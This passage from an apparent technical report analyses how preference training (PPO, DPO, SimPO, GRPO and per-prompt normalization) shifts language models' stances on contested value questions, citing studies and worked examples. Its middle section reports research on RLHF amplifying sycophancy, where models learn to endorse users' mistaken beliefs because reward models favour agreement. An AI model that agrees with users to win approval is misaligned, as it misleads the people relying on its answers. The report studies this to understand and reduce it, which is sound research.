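The two-prompt example gave each prompt its own parameter. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update meant to improve its answers about cooking can also alter its answers about immigration. Training can therefore change the model's answers to a contested prompt even when that prompt has no reward spread, which is the most important qualification to the third premise.

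*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this effect in supervised fine-tuning. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a version for reinforcement learning. When the learning rate is small, the change in the model's output on any prompt is approximately a sum over all the training samples. Each sample contributes in proportion to its reward and to its similarity to that prompt, as measured by the neural tangent kernel.

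Part of this similarity comes from the model's internal representations of text, which are rather alike across samples. Tomihari measured the average cosine similarity between different samples' representations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and found 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. Tomihari also proves that when these similarities are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the prompt. Rewarding a cautious opening phrase on medical questions could therefore make it more likely on political ones.

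The other part of the kernel distinguishes better between prompts, so a cosine of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of an update carries over. But even a small transfer can matter. In the two-prompt example, the initial gradient was 0.74 on the consensus prompt and 0.10 on the contested one. If a fifth of the consensus update carried over, it would move the contested prompt by 0.15, more than that prompt's own rewards would.

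The direction of this movement need not reflect what raters think about the contested issue. Updates from thousands of unrelated prompts may largely cancel out, but if they share a tendency, such as a preference for hedged answers, they can add up to a consistent change. Fulay and colleagues found a comparable transfer in reward models, which came to favor left-leaning statements after training on factual material.

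On contested prompts in the training set, the KL penalty has no effect at first, but it pulls an answer's probability back once spillover has moved it. This pull is weak when β is 0.1 or below, and the penalty does not act directly on prompts outside the training set.

The practical way to detect spillover is to compare a model's stances before and after training. In principle, the kernel would show which consensus prompts affect which contested ones, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* notes that calculating it directly is infeasible for models with around 7 billion parameters.

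## What preference training changes on value questions

If training concentrates on consensus prompts, a model's answers to value questions should hardly change during preference training. Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Value Drifts* by recording models' stances throughout training. They found mostly small changes, but split votes probably don't explain why.

### How *Value Drifts* measured stance

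The questions came from PRISM, for which people in 75 countries wrote 8,100 prompts, many of them about values. GPT-4o rewrote statements as questions and removed prompts that did not raise a value issue with several sides. The researchers then drew 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty.

At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward its topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities across each topic's questions. Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in one of these averages during a stage of training. A drift of 0.10 in support means the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 10 percentage points.

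The stance labels seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and found 92% agreement, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. But the measured drift is an average, so it could be zero if a model became more supportive on half the immigration questions and less supportive on the other half.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Bhatia and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

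Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts reflect the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals.

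The researchers then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The paper concludes that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift". Its own results for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
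| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the paper gives as an example of fine-tuning shaping a model's values. It would be fairer to describe the effects of preference training as "smaller than the largest fine-tuning shifts" than as "minimal".

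Neutrality fell in all nine cases. Judging from the paper's discussion, these figures appear to be for the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, which had learned to refuse many such questions. If UltraFeedback's ratings favor answers over refusals, training on them would make the model take sides more often even if the ratings favored neither side. The direction of the shift also depended on the algorithm, since the same preference data moved the model toward supporting immigration under PPO and SimPO but mainly toward opposing it under DPO.

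### Training on opposed answers

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that drift was small because the two answers in a typical preference pair take nearly the same stance. They compared the stance probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets and found very small differences for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style.

They therefore built a dataset in which the answers did disagree. A larger Qwen model wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing one. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed on immigration:

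| Model and fine-tuning data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3B, Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

DPO could greatly change the stances of the WildChat-tuned models. On abortion, it raised the Llama model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.84 with one set of labels and its probability of an opposing answer by 0.90 with the other. PPO hardly changed the same model's stances, raising the probability of the preferred stance by at most 0.14 on any topic.

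The paper attributes PPO's stability to the KL penalty, and reducing the penalty's weight did allow more drift. But the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its normal weight of 0.05 is weak. With that weight, a reward margin of just 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by e^20, or nearly 500 million, at the optimum, so PPO must have stopped far short of the optimum.

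DPO's larger effect may be partly due to its learning rate, which was 20 times PPO's. SimPO used the same low learning rate as PPO and also changed the model much less than DPO did, even though it has no KL penalty. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its objective, which changes the model little once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

The Alpaca-tuned Llama model is a further problem for the KL explanation. When the data favored opposition, PPO raised the probability of opposing answers by between 0.16 and 0.54, depending on the topic. On 8 of the 11 topics, it moved this model further than DPO did. (The paper lists exactly the same changes for the Alpaca-tuned Qwen model, probably through a copying error, so they count as evidence about only one model.)

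The difference could come from how much reward scores varied across each model's answers. PPO learns only from answers the policy writes, and the WildChat-tuned Llama model was neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time before preference training. If the reward model gave those neutral answers similar scores, PPO had little signal to learn from. The Alpaca-tuned model took sides more often, so its answers may have received more varied scores. DPO does not have this limitation because it trains on supplied answers, including ones the policy would rarely write. Measuring the spread of reward scores for both models would test this explanation.

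### Why small drift is weak evidence of cancelled votes

The small drift on ordinary preference data is consistent with the argument's conclusion but does little to support its reasoning, because in most of the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the stances were too similar for raters to disagree about.

UltraFeedback is an especially poor test because AI models supplied its ratings, so political disagreement among human raters could not have reduced the margins. HH-RLHF uses human judgments but has only one rater per prompt, so it does not show how a larger group of raters would have split.

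The synthetic data has the opposite limitation. Its answers conflict sharply, but every label favors the same side. A better test would keep those answers and vary the share of labels favoring each side, perhaps from 50/50 through 60/40 to 95/5. If the argument is right, drift should increase as the labels become more one-sided.

*Value Drifts* also measured only value questions, so it can't show whether answers to consensus prompts change more. The greater influence of fine-tuning may not be specific to values, since Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 analysis that found a similar pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini.

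### When every candidate has the same values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, explains why preference pairs contain so little disagreement about values. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests. One answer was a language model's default. The researchers prepared the other three, one balanced and two expressing opposite values.

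The study focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 leading language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human participants' scores fell within the models' range.

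Votes on values are hard to collect when a model's candidate replies express similar values. If a person says "I'm struggling with a loss", some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but a comparison can't reveal that preference if both replies are secular. In one study that sampled sets of four answers from one model, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

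The team then tested whether models could learn values from such answers. GPT-4o labelled pairs of answers according to a single value, for example by always choosing the more traditional one. The team used these labels to train Llama models by several methods, including DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time. Even candidates from 21 different models did not help much.

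To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the trained models' win rates rose to between roughly 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the exact win rates depend on how it interpreted each value, but it did both for all the sets of candidates.

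Learning failed in these experiments because the candidate answers were too alike. Votes did not cancel, since a single judge always favored the same value. Similar answers can also be a problem in policy training. If a policy writes only secular answers, the difference between secular and religious values adds nothing to the spread of its rewards, no matter how much higher the reward model scores one than the other.

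The team used its method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to estimate roughly how opinion divides on each.

### What training rewards when stances cancel

Pooling ratings from both political camps preserves the preferences they share but weakens them. Suppose half the raters judging answers about immigration are left-wing and half are right-wing, and each favors their own side's answers by a margin of 4. Every rater also favors answers with headings by a margin of 1. The policy can write a left-wing or right-wing answer, with or without headings.

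Votes for the two sides cancel out, so left-wing and right-wing answers of the same format get equal scores, but headings still raise an answer's score. When only one of two answers has headings, it wins 73% of the votes if both take the same side. It wins only 52% if they take opposite sides, because most people vote for their own side regardless of format. If all pairs are equally common, answers with headings get fitted scores 0.51 higher than those without.

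That is about half the margin each rater would give, but it is enough to change the policy. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of using headings are about 170 times the reference model's. The balance between left and right is the same in both.

Stance can still change if it correlates with a rewarded feature. If the reference model tends to use headings for left-wing arguments and plain prose for right-wing ones, rewarding headings will also make left-wing answers more common, independently of how raters voted on immigration.

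Format and length were common sources of disagreement among real raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but a feature still gets a positive margin if a consistent majority prefers it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that answer style can sway votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference. Response speed may also matter, since people may see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. AI judges have similar biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that they prefer longer answers and text that they find easy to predict.

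### Familiar phrasing

People also tend to like text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α measures how much raters favor answers that the reference model considers likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives a policy proportional to

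π_ref(y|x)^γ · e^( r_true(x, y) / β ),  with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely. On a contested prompt where opposing stances cancel out, the model can therefore favor one answer over another because its wording is more familiar.

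The researchers looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same correctness score. The answer that was more predictable according to a language model tended to get a higher overall helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one language model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another.

This is good evidence of a preference for predictable text, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that improbable text is often defective.

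The size of the effect on a trained policy is also uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7, a very large effect. If α applies to the per-token average, γ for a 200-token answer would be only about 1.03.

Even moderate sharpening could change a model's stance because it acts on individual answers. Suppose a model refuses a political question 20% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 80 supportive answers, each with a probability of 1%. If γ is 2, the share of refusals rises from 20% to 83%. Refusals become more common because the refusal is the most likely single answer, even though most of the original answers were supportive.

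The alternatives do not disappear entirely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, recovered about two thirds of the original model's diversity in creative writing.

### Agreement with the user

Raters who disagree on a value question may also share a preference for answers that agree with the user. Votes for and against immigration can cancel out across a dataset, but the reward model can still learn to reward agreement if raters prefer supportive replies to users who support immigration and opposing replies to users who oppose it.

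Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how this happens. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any behavior. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. In this report's notation, training to the optimum changes the probability of agreement by

Cov( g(y), e^( r(x, y) / β ) ) / E[ e^( r(x, y) / β ) ]

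where the covariance and the average are both over the reference model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β). With a strong KL penalty, this is nearly the same as having a higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough.

A small reward gap can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and all agreeing answers score 0.2 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2, so the model agrees 88% of the time. If half its users favor immigration and half oppose it, the model will still support each side equally often overall. The natural way to measure a model's own stance is to ask questions that do not reveal the user's view, but this could fail to detect the change.

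Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. Raters may find an agreeable answer more supportive even when they don't share the user's view. Or they may prefer answers that match their own opinion, which rewards agreement with the user when the rater also wrote the prompt. The researchers therefore conjecture that having someone else judge the answers would reduce sycophancy.

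The experiments used factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers next had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

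None of this work tested value questions. Raters who know the answer to a factual question have a reason to reject a response that agrees with a mistake. Contested questions have no agreed answer to check against, so the pull toward agreement could well be stronger.

Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would restore the original 50% rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. But this method depends on detecting agreement reliably, and they note that selective framing can make a soft endorsement look neutral.

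### Collapse among equally rewarded answers

Training can make one answer dominate another even when both get the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, for training on problems with checkable answers, where correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. A model that uses all the correct solutions equally often earns the same reward as a model that always uses the same one.

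Random sampling breaks the tie. In each round, the policy writes K answers to a prompt, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Two correct answers, A and B, get the same push per sample, but the one that appears more often gets more pushes. On average, the log of the ratio between their probabilities changes by

η · a · K · ( π(A|x) − π(B|x) )

where η is the learning rate and a is the *advantage*, which measures how far a correct answer's reward is above the average for the prompt. If A gets ahead by chance, it tends to move further ahead. B eventually becomes too rare to sample. With eight samples per round, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of not appearing at all.

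Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO, starting with equal probabilities for the three correct outputs. In all five runs, one correct output came to dominate the other two. The first output dominated in three runs, and each of the others in one. When the starting probabilities were unequal, the correct output with the highest starting probability always dominated.

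The equivalent on a contested prompt would be a policy that writes left-wing and right-wing answers equally well but ends up giving only one side because of chance early in training. Neither the raters' votes nor the reward model would have favored that side. The policy might settle on different sides for different prompts, although its shared parameters could spread one prompt's result to others.

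This kind of collapse requires some sampled answers to be worse than others, because the policy isn't updated when they all get the same reward. Real answers to a political question usually vary in quality, so training would make the badly written ones less likely. It would also give the largest boost to whichever stance appeared most often among the good ones.

The experiment also used no KL penalty. Such a penalty would pull equally rewarded answers back toward their original proportions, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that it only counteracts the pressure to collapse, without removing it, and that developers must tune it carefully.

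Further training can reverse collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two of a model's independent answers to the same question match, divided by how often two people's answers match. If people split 60/40 but a model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, this ratio is about 1.8. On three large public-opinion surveys, three of the four models tested began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough supervised fine-tuning on people's responses, all four had ratios close to 1.

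## What per-prompt normalization does to contested prompts

Per-prompt normalization undercuts the third premise by putting small reward differences on the same scale as large ones. It is a step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training reasoning models.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for training on mathematics. PPO needs a second trained network to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO estimates this from the policy's own answers:

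1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from every score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation.
5. It makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely, in proportion to their size.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the answer's advantage:

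A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / ( std(r) + ε )

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As in PPO, a KL penalty and a limit on the size of each update keep the policy from changing too much.

Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that it reduces random variation without changing the average direction of the update. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation is disputed. The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits this division, along with a separate adjustment for answer length. Another option is to divide by a single standard deviation calculated over the whole batch of prompts.

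### Two prompts under three rules

Suppose a reward model matches the votes on the earlier 60/40 and 95/5 prompts, and the policy writes four answers to each prompt, two on each side. On the contested prompt, the margin between the two sides is 0.41, so the rewards are about 0.2 above and below their mean. On the consensus prompt, they are 1.47 above and below it.

| Rule | Contested prompt (60/40) | Consensus prompt (95/5) |
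|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | ±0.2 | ±1.47 |
| Also divide by the batch-wide standard deviation (1.05) | ±0.19 | ±1.40 |
| Also divide by each prompt's own standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |

Batch-wide division still leaves the contested prompt with about a seventh of the weight, whereas per-prompt division removes the imbalance. The vanishing-gradient theorem still holds, but every prompt now has a spread of 1, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect contested prompts to move more slowly.

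The only exception is an exact tie, which produces no update. If the scores differ by even 0.001, the advantages are again ±1, as long as ε is much smaller than that difference. Reward models give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties between different answers are very rare.

### The size of the majority drops out

In the earlier example with no KL penalty, the contested prompt had reached only 61% for the majority's answer when the consensus prompt reached 90%. With the division, both prompts reach 90% at the same time if the scores are noise-free.

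The division also changes where training ends up. Suppose a prompt has two answers with margin m, and the policy gives the favored one with probability q. The reward spread is m·√(q(1 − q)), so dividing the margin by the spread leaves

1 / √( q(1 − q) )

Per-prompt normalization cancels the margin, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same push, and only which answer wins matters. Majority labels have a similar effect when a developer fits a reward model. Normalization acts during policy training, so careful soft labels do not prevent its effect.

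With groups of eight, a KL penalty weight of 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model settles at giving the favored answer about 91% of the time on both prompts. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would lead to 59% on the contested prompt and 93% on the other, close to the vote shares. At the more usual weight of 0.1, the contested prompt would reach about 97% even without the division, so there the division mostly speeds up the shift to the majority's answer.

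*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a similar exaggeration when models learned to predict uncertain outcomes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation pushed them toward overconfident predictions, while updates without this division were approximately unbiased.

### What else the division amplifies

These calculations assume that every score is accurate. Real reward models make errors, which the division enlarges along with everything else. Suppose each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In large groups, the figures would be:

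| | Contested prompt | Consensus prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from real differences | 0.04 | 2.16 |
| Variance from noise | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of variance that is real | 31% | 96% |
| Real differences after division | ±0.55 | ±0.98 |
| Standard deviation of noise after division | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The division restores pressure on the contested prompt, raising the real difference there from 14% to 57% of the difference on the consensus prompt. But noise that affected both prompts equally before is now about four times as strong on the contested prompt as on the consensus one.

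Per-prompt normalization also amplifies style preferences that raters share. In the earlier example of two equal political camps, preferences about stance cancelled out, and answers with headings scored 0.51 higher than those without. If half the sampled answers have headings and nothing else differs, per-prompt division turns that gap into advantages of ±1. On a consensus prompt where answers also differ by ±1.47 in quality, the same preference for headings would contribute only ±0.17. The model would therefore learn to use headings mainly from questions on which raters disagreed about everything else. Normalization would amplify any typicality bias, a preference for familiar wording, in the same way.

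This effect depends on the answers having similar scores overall. If differences in clarity or accuracy add a variance of 1 to the scores, the total standard deviation is about 1.02, and dividing by it leaves a stance difference of ±0.2 at about ±0.2. The division also wouldn't change much for the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref, because their margins on pairs that split the raters were already about as large as their margins on pairs the raters agreed on.

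Scores on consensus prompts can also become nearly equal. Once the policy gives a good answer 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain only good answers. An automatic checker would give all eight the same score, so the group would produce no update. A reward model would still give slightly different scores, and normalization would scale those differences up to the usual size. Noise can therefore keep changing the policy on prompts it has already learned.

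### Groups of two

When a group has two answers, the higher-scoring one always gets +1 and the lower-scoring one −1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, note that normalization keeps only the sign of the score difference. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, likewise show that GRPO's rewards reduce to pairwise preferences in groups of two.

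Noise can make the sign wrong. With the same noise as before and one answer from each side, the majority's answer scores higher about 57% of the time on a 52/48 prompt, about 83% on a 60/40 prompt, and almost always on the 95/5 prompt. A slim majority wins fewer of these comparisons, so its average push is weaker. Noise therefore restores some of the information about the majority's size that the division removes.

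When the policy gives both stances equally often, half the pairs contain two answers with the same stance. Their scores then differ only because of wording, quality and noise, but per-prompt normalization makes the update as large as it would be for two answers with opposite stances.

Gao and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of opinion in different countries, using survey questions. With two answers per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority's view. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 without the division and 0.51 with it. The researchers' alternative, Team-GRPO, avoided the collapse. Subtracting the mean was enough to cause the collapse, and each answer's reward depended on the other answer in its group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the division affects training on a pooled reward model, where each answer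 has its own score.

### Training without the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chatbot prompts. The model generated eight answers per prompt, which an existing Bradley–Terry reward model scored. They also tried two rewards that combined quality with diversity, one based on distinctive four-word sequences and the other on differences in meaning.

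The table gives each result with the division, then without it. The first two columns are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last is the number of distinct answers the model gives in ten attempts.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality and distinctive word sequences | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
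| Quality and differences in meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. With the quality-only reward, though, it recovered only about 6% of the drop in distinct answers from the 5.28 the model gave before training.

Li and colleagues explain the improvement by treating each score as true quality plus noise. When true differences are small, the division magnifies the noise. Without the division, differences keep their original scale. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. The researchers trained one model per method, and the uncertainty ranges for the quality-only Arena-Hard results overlap slightly. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. A comparison with batch-wide division could have separated that effect from the reweighting of individual prompts.

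Li and colleagues found that the division had little effect in mathematics, where a checker marks answers right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model after 80 training steps on school mathematics problems. Four variants of GRPO averaged between 49.7% and 53.7% accuracy, while two runs of the same variant could differ by 1.8 points.

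Leaving out the division can also keep a model from learning part of its task. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to use software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for formatting it correctly. Models trained with ordinary GRPO used the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

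### A lower limit on the noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give the noise argument a mathematical form. Let V be a prompt's reward variance, σ² the part of it due to noise, and K the number of sampled answers. With the division, the average squared error of the prompt's estimated gradient is at least

( 1 / K ) · ( σ² / V ) · E‖∇ log π‖²

The last factor measures how sensitive the answers' probabilities are to the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the limit rises as V falls. The rise is bounded because V includes the noise, so σ²/V never exceeds 1. In the example with noise of 0.3, the ratio is 0.69 for the contested prompt and 0.04 for the consensus prompt, so if the prompts are otherwise alike, the minimum error is about 17 times as large on the contested one. Without the division, the limit would be the same for both.

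The division in per-prompt normalization does harm by giving a noisy prompt more weight in a batch that also contains clearer ones. It does not make the prompt's own update noisier relative to its signal, because it enlarges signal and noise equally.

Experiments on games and reasoning tasks support the idea that models learn less from prompts with low reward variance. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using only one quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1% of test puzzles when trained on the highest-variance quarter and 11.0% when trained on the lowest-variance quarter. Dropping low-variance prompts raised average success on four tasks by 3.7 points for GRPO but only 0.8 for Dr. GRPO. The smaller gain for Dr. GRPO is expected, because it already gives those prompts little weight.

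The theorem fits reward models imperfectly because it assumes that the same answer can receive different rewards on different occasions, whereas a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors are tied to particular wordings, so more samples will not average them out if the policy keeps using those wordings. The policy may then learn the errors, which is arguably worse than random noise.

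*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) studies random errors in right-or-wrong marks. It proves that such errors weaken the training signal and lower the policy's final success rate, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Estimating how often the marks are wrong and correcting for it raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points. This correction would make no sense for split votes on immigration, because a minority vote there is not an error.

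### The case for normalization

The best argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it adjusts the step size to suit each prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's reward variance limits the curvature of its objective, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. A large step is risky where the curvature is high, because the slope may change before the step ends. The division shortens steps on high-variance prompts, where the curvature can be high, and lengthens them on low-variance prompts, where it must be low.

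Under some simplifying assumptions, including that updates for different prompts do not interfere, dividing by each prompt's reward standard deviation improves the guaranteed speed of convergence whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The maximum standard deviation for right-or-wrong rewards is 0.5.

In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics faster with per-prompt division than with batch-wide division or none. After 300 steps, the model trained with per-prompt division led the one trained without division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead later narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on a harder training set. When that model could already solve most of the training problems, the three rules gave statistically indistinguishable results.

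Part of this argument carries over to contested prompts. If all the rewards on a prompt shrink to a tenth of their size, so do the slope and the curvature, which makes a step ten times as large equally safe. Normalization can therefore safely enlarge the update on a contested prompt whose rewards differ only slightly.

But the proof assumes exact gradients and error-free rewards, so it leaves out the noise that makes large steps on flat prompts harmful. Ge and colleagues leave the extension to RLHF for future work. Faster training also brings the policy to the correct answer sooner on a mathematics problem, but on a contested prompt it brings the policy to the majority's answer sooner, even though that answer's fitted reward is only slightly higher.

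### A half-solved problem is not a contested prompt

Critics of the division often say that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. This *difficulty bias* is compatible with the claim that the division increases pressure on contested prompts, which are neither. The two seem to conflict only if an even split in the raters' votes is confused with an even split in the model's results.

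If a model solves a mathematics problem half the time, half its answers score 1 and half score 0. The standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible with such rewards. On a prompt that splits raters evenly, it should be close to 0. The division affects these cases in opposite ways:

| Prompt | Reward spread | Effect of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem solved 50% of the time | 0.50 | Doubles the advantages |
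| Mathematics problem solved 5% or 95% of the time | 0.22 | Multiplies them by 4.6 |
| Raters split 60/40 | 0.20 | Multiplies them by 5 |
| Raters split 95/5 | 1.47 | Multiplies them by 0.68 |

The half-solved problem gets the smallest boost of any mathematics problem, while the contested prompt gets a much larger boost than the consensus prompt.

Bay and Yearick calculate that the boost for a problem with success rate p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Their work and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) both show that, with large groups, GRPO maximizes a rescaled success rate proportional to arcsin √p. On this scale, improving from 5% to 10% counts almost twice as much as improving from 50% to 55%.

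A problem the model solves half the time still produces the largest update overall when rewards are divided by their standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the update is proportional to the standard deviation with this division and to its square without it. Both are greatest at a success rate of 50%, and the division only narrows the gap between that problem and the rest.

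They estimated the effect using 215,608 mathematics problems and the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contributed 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it.

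Extra weight on hard problems may well be useful, since a rare correct answer is still correct. That reason doesn't apply to contested prompts, where the spread in rewards is small because the raters as a group don't clearly favor either answer.

### The missing experiment

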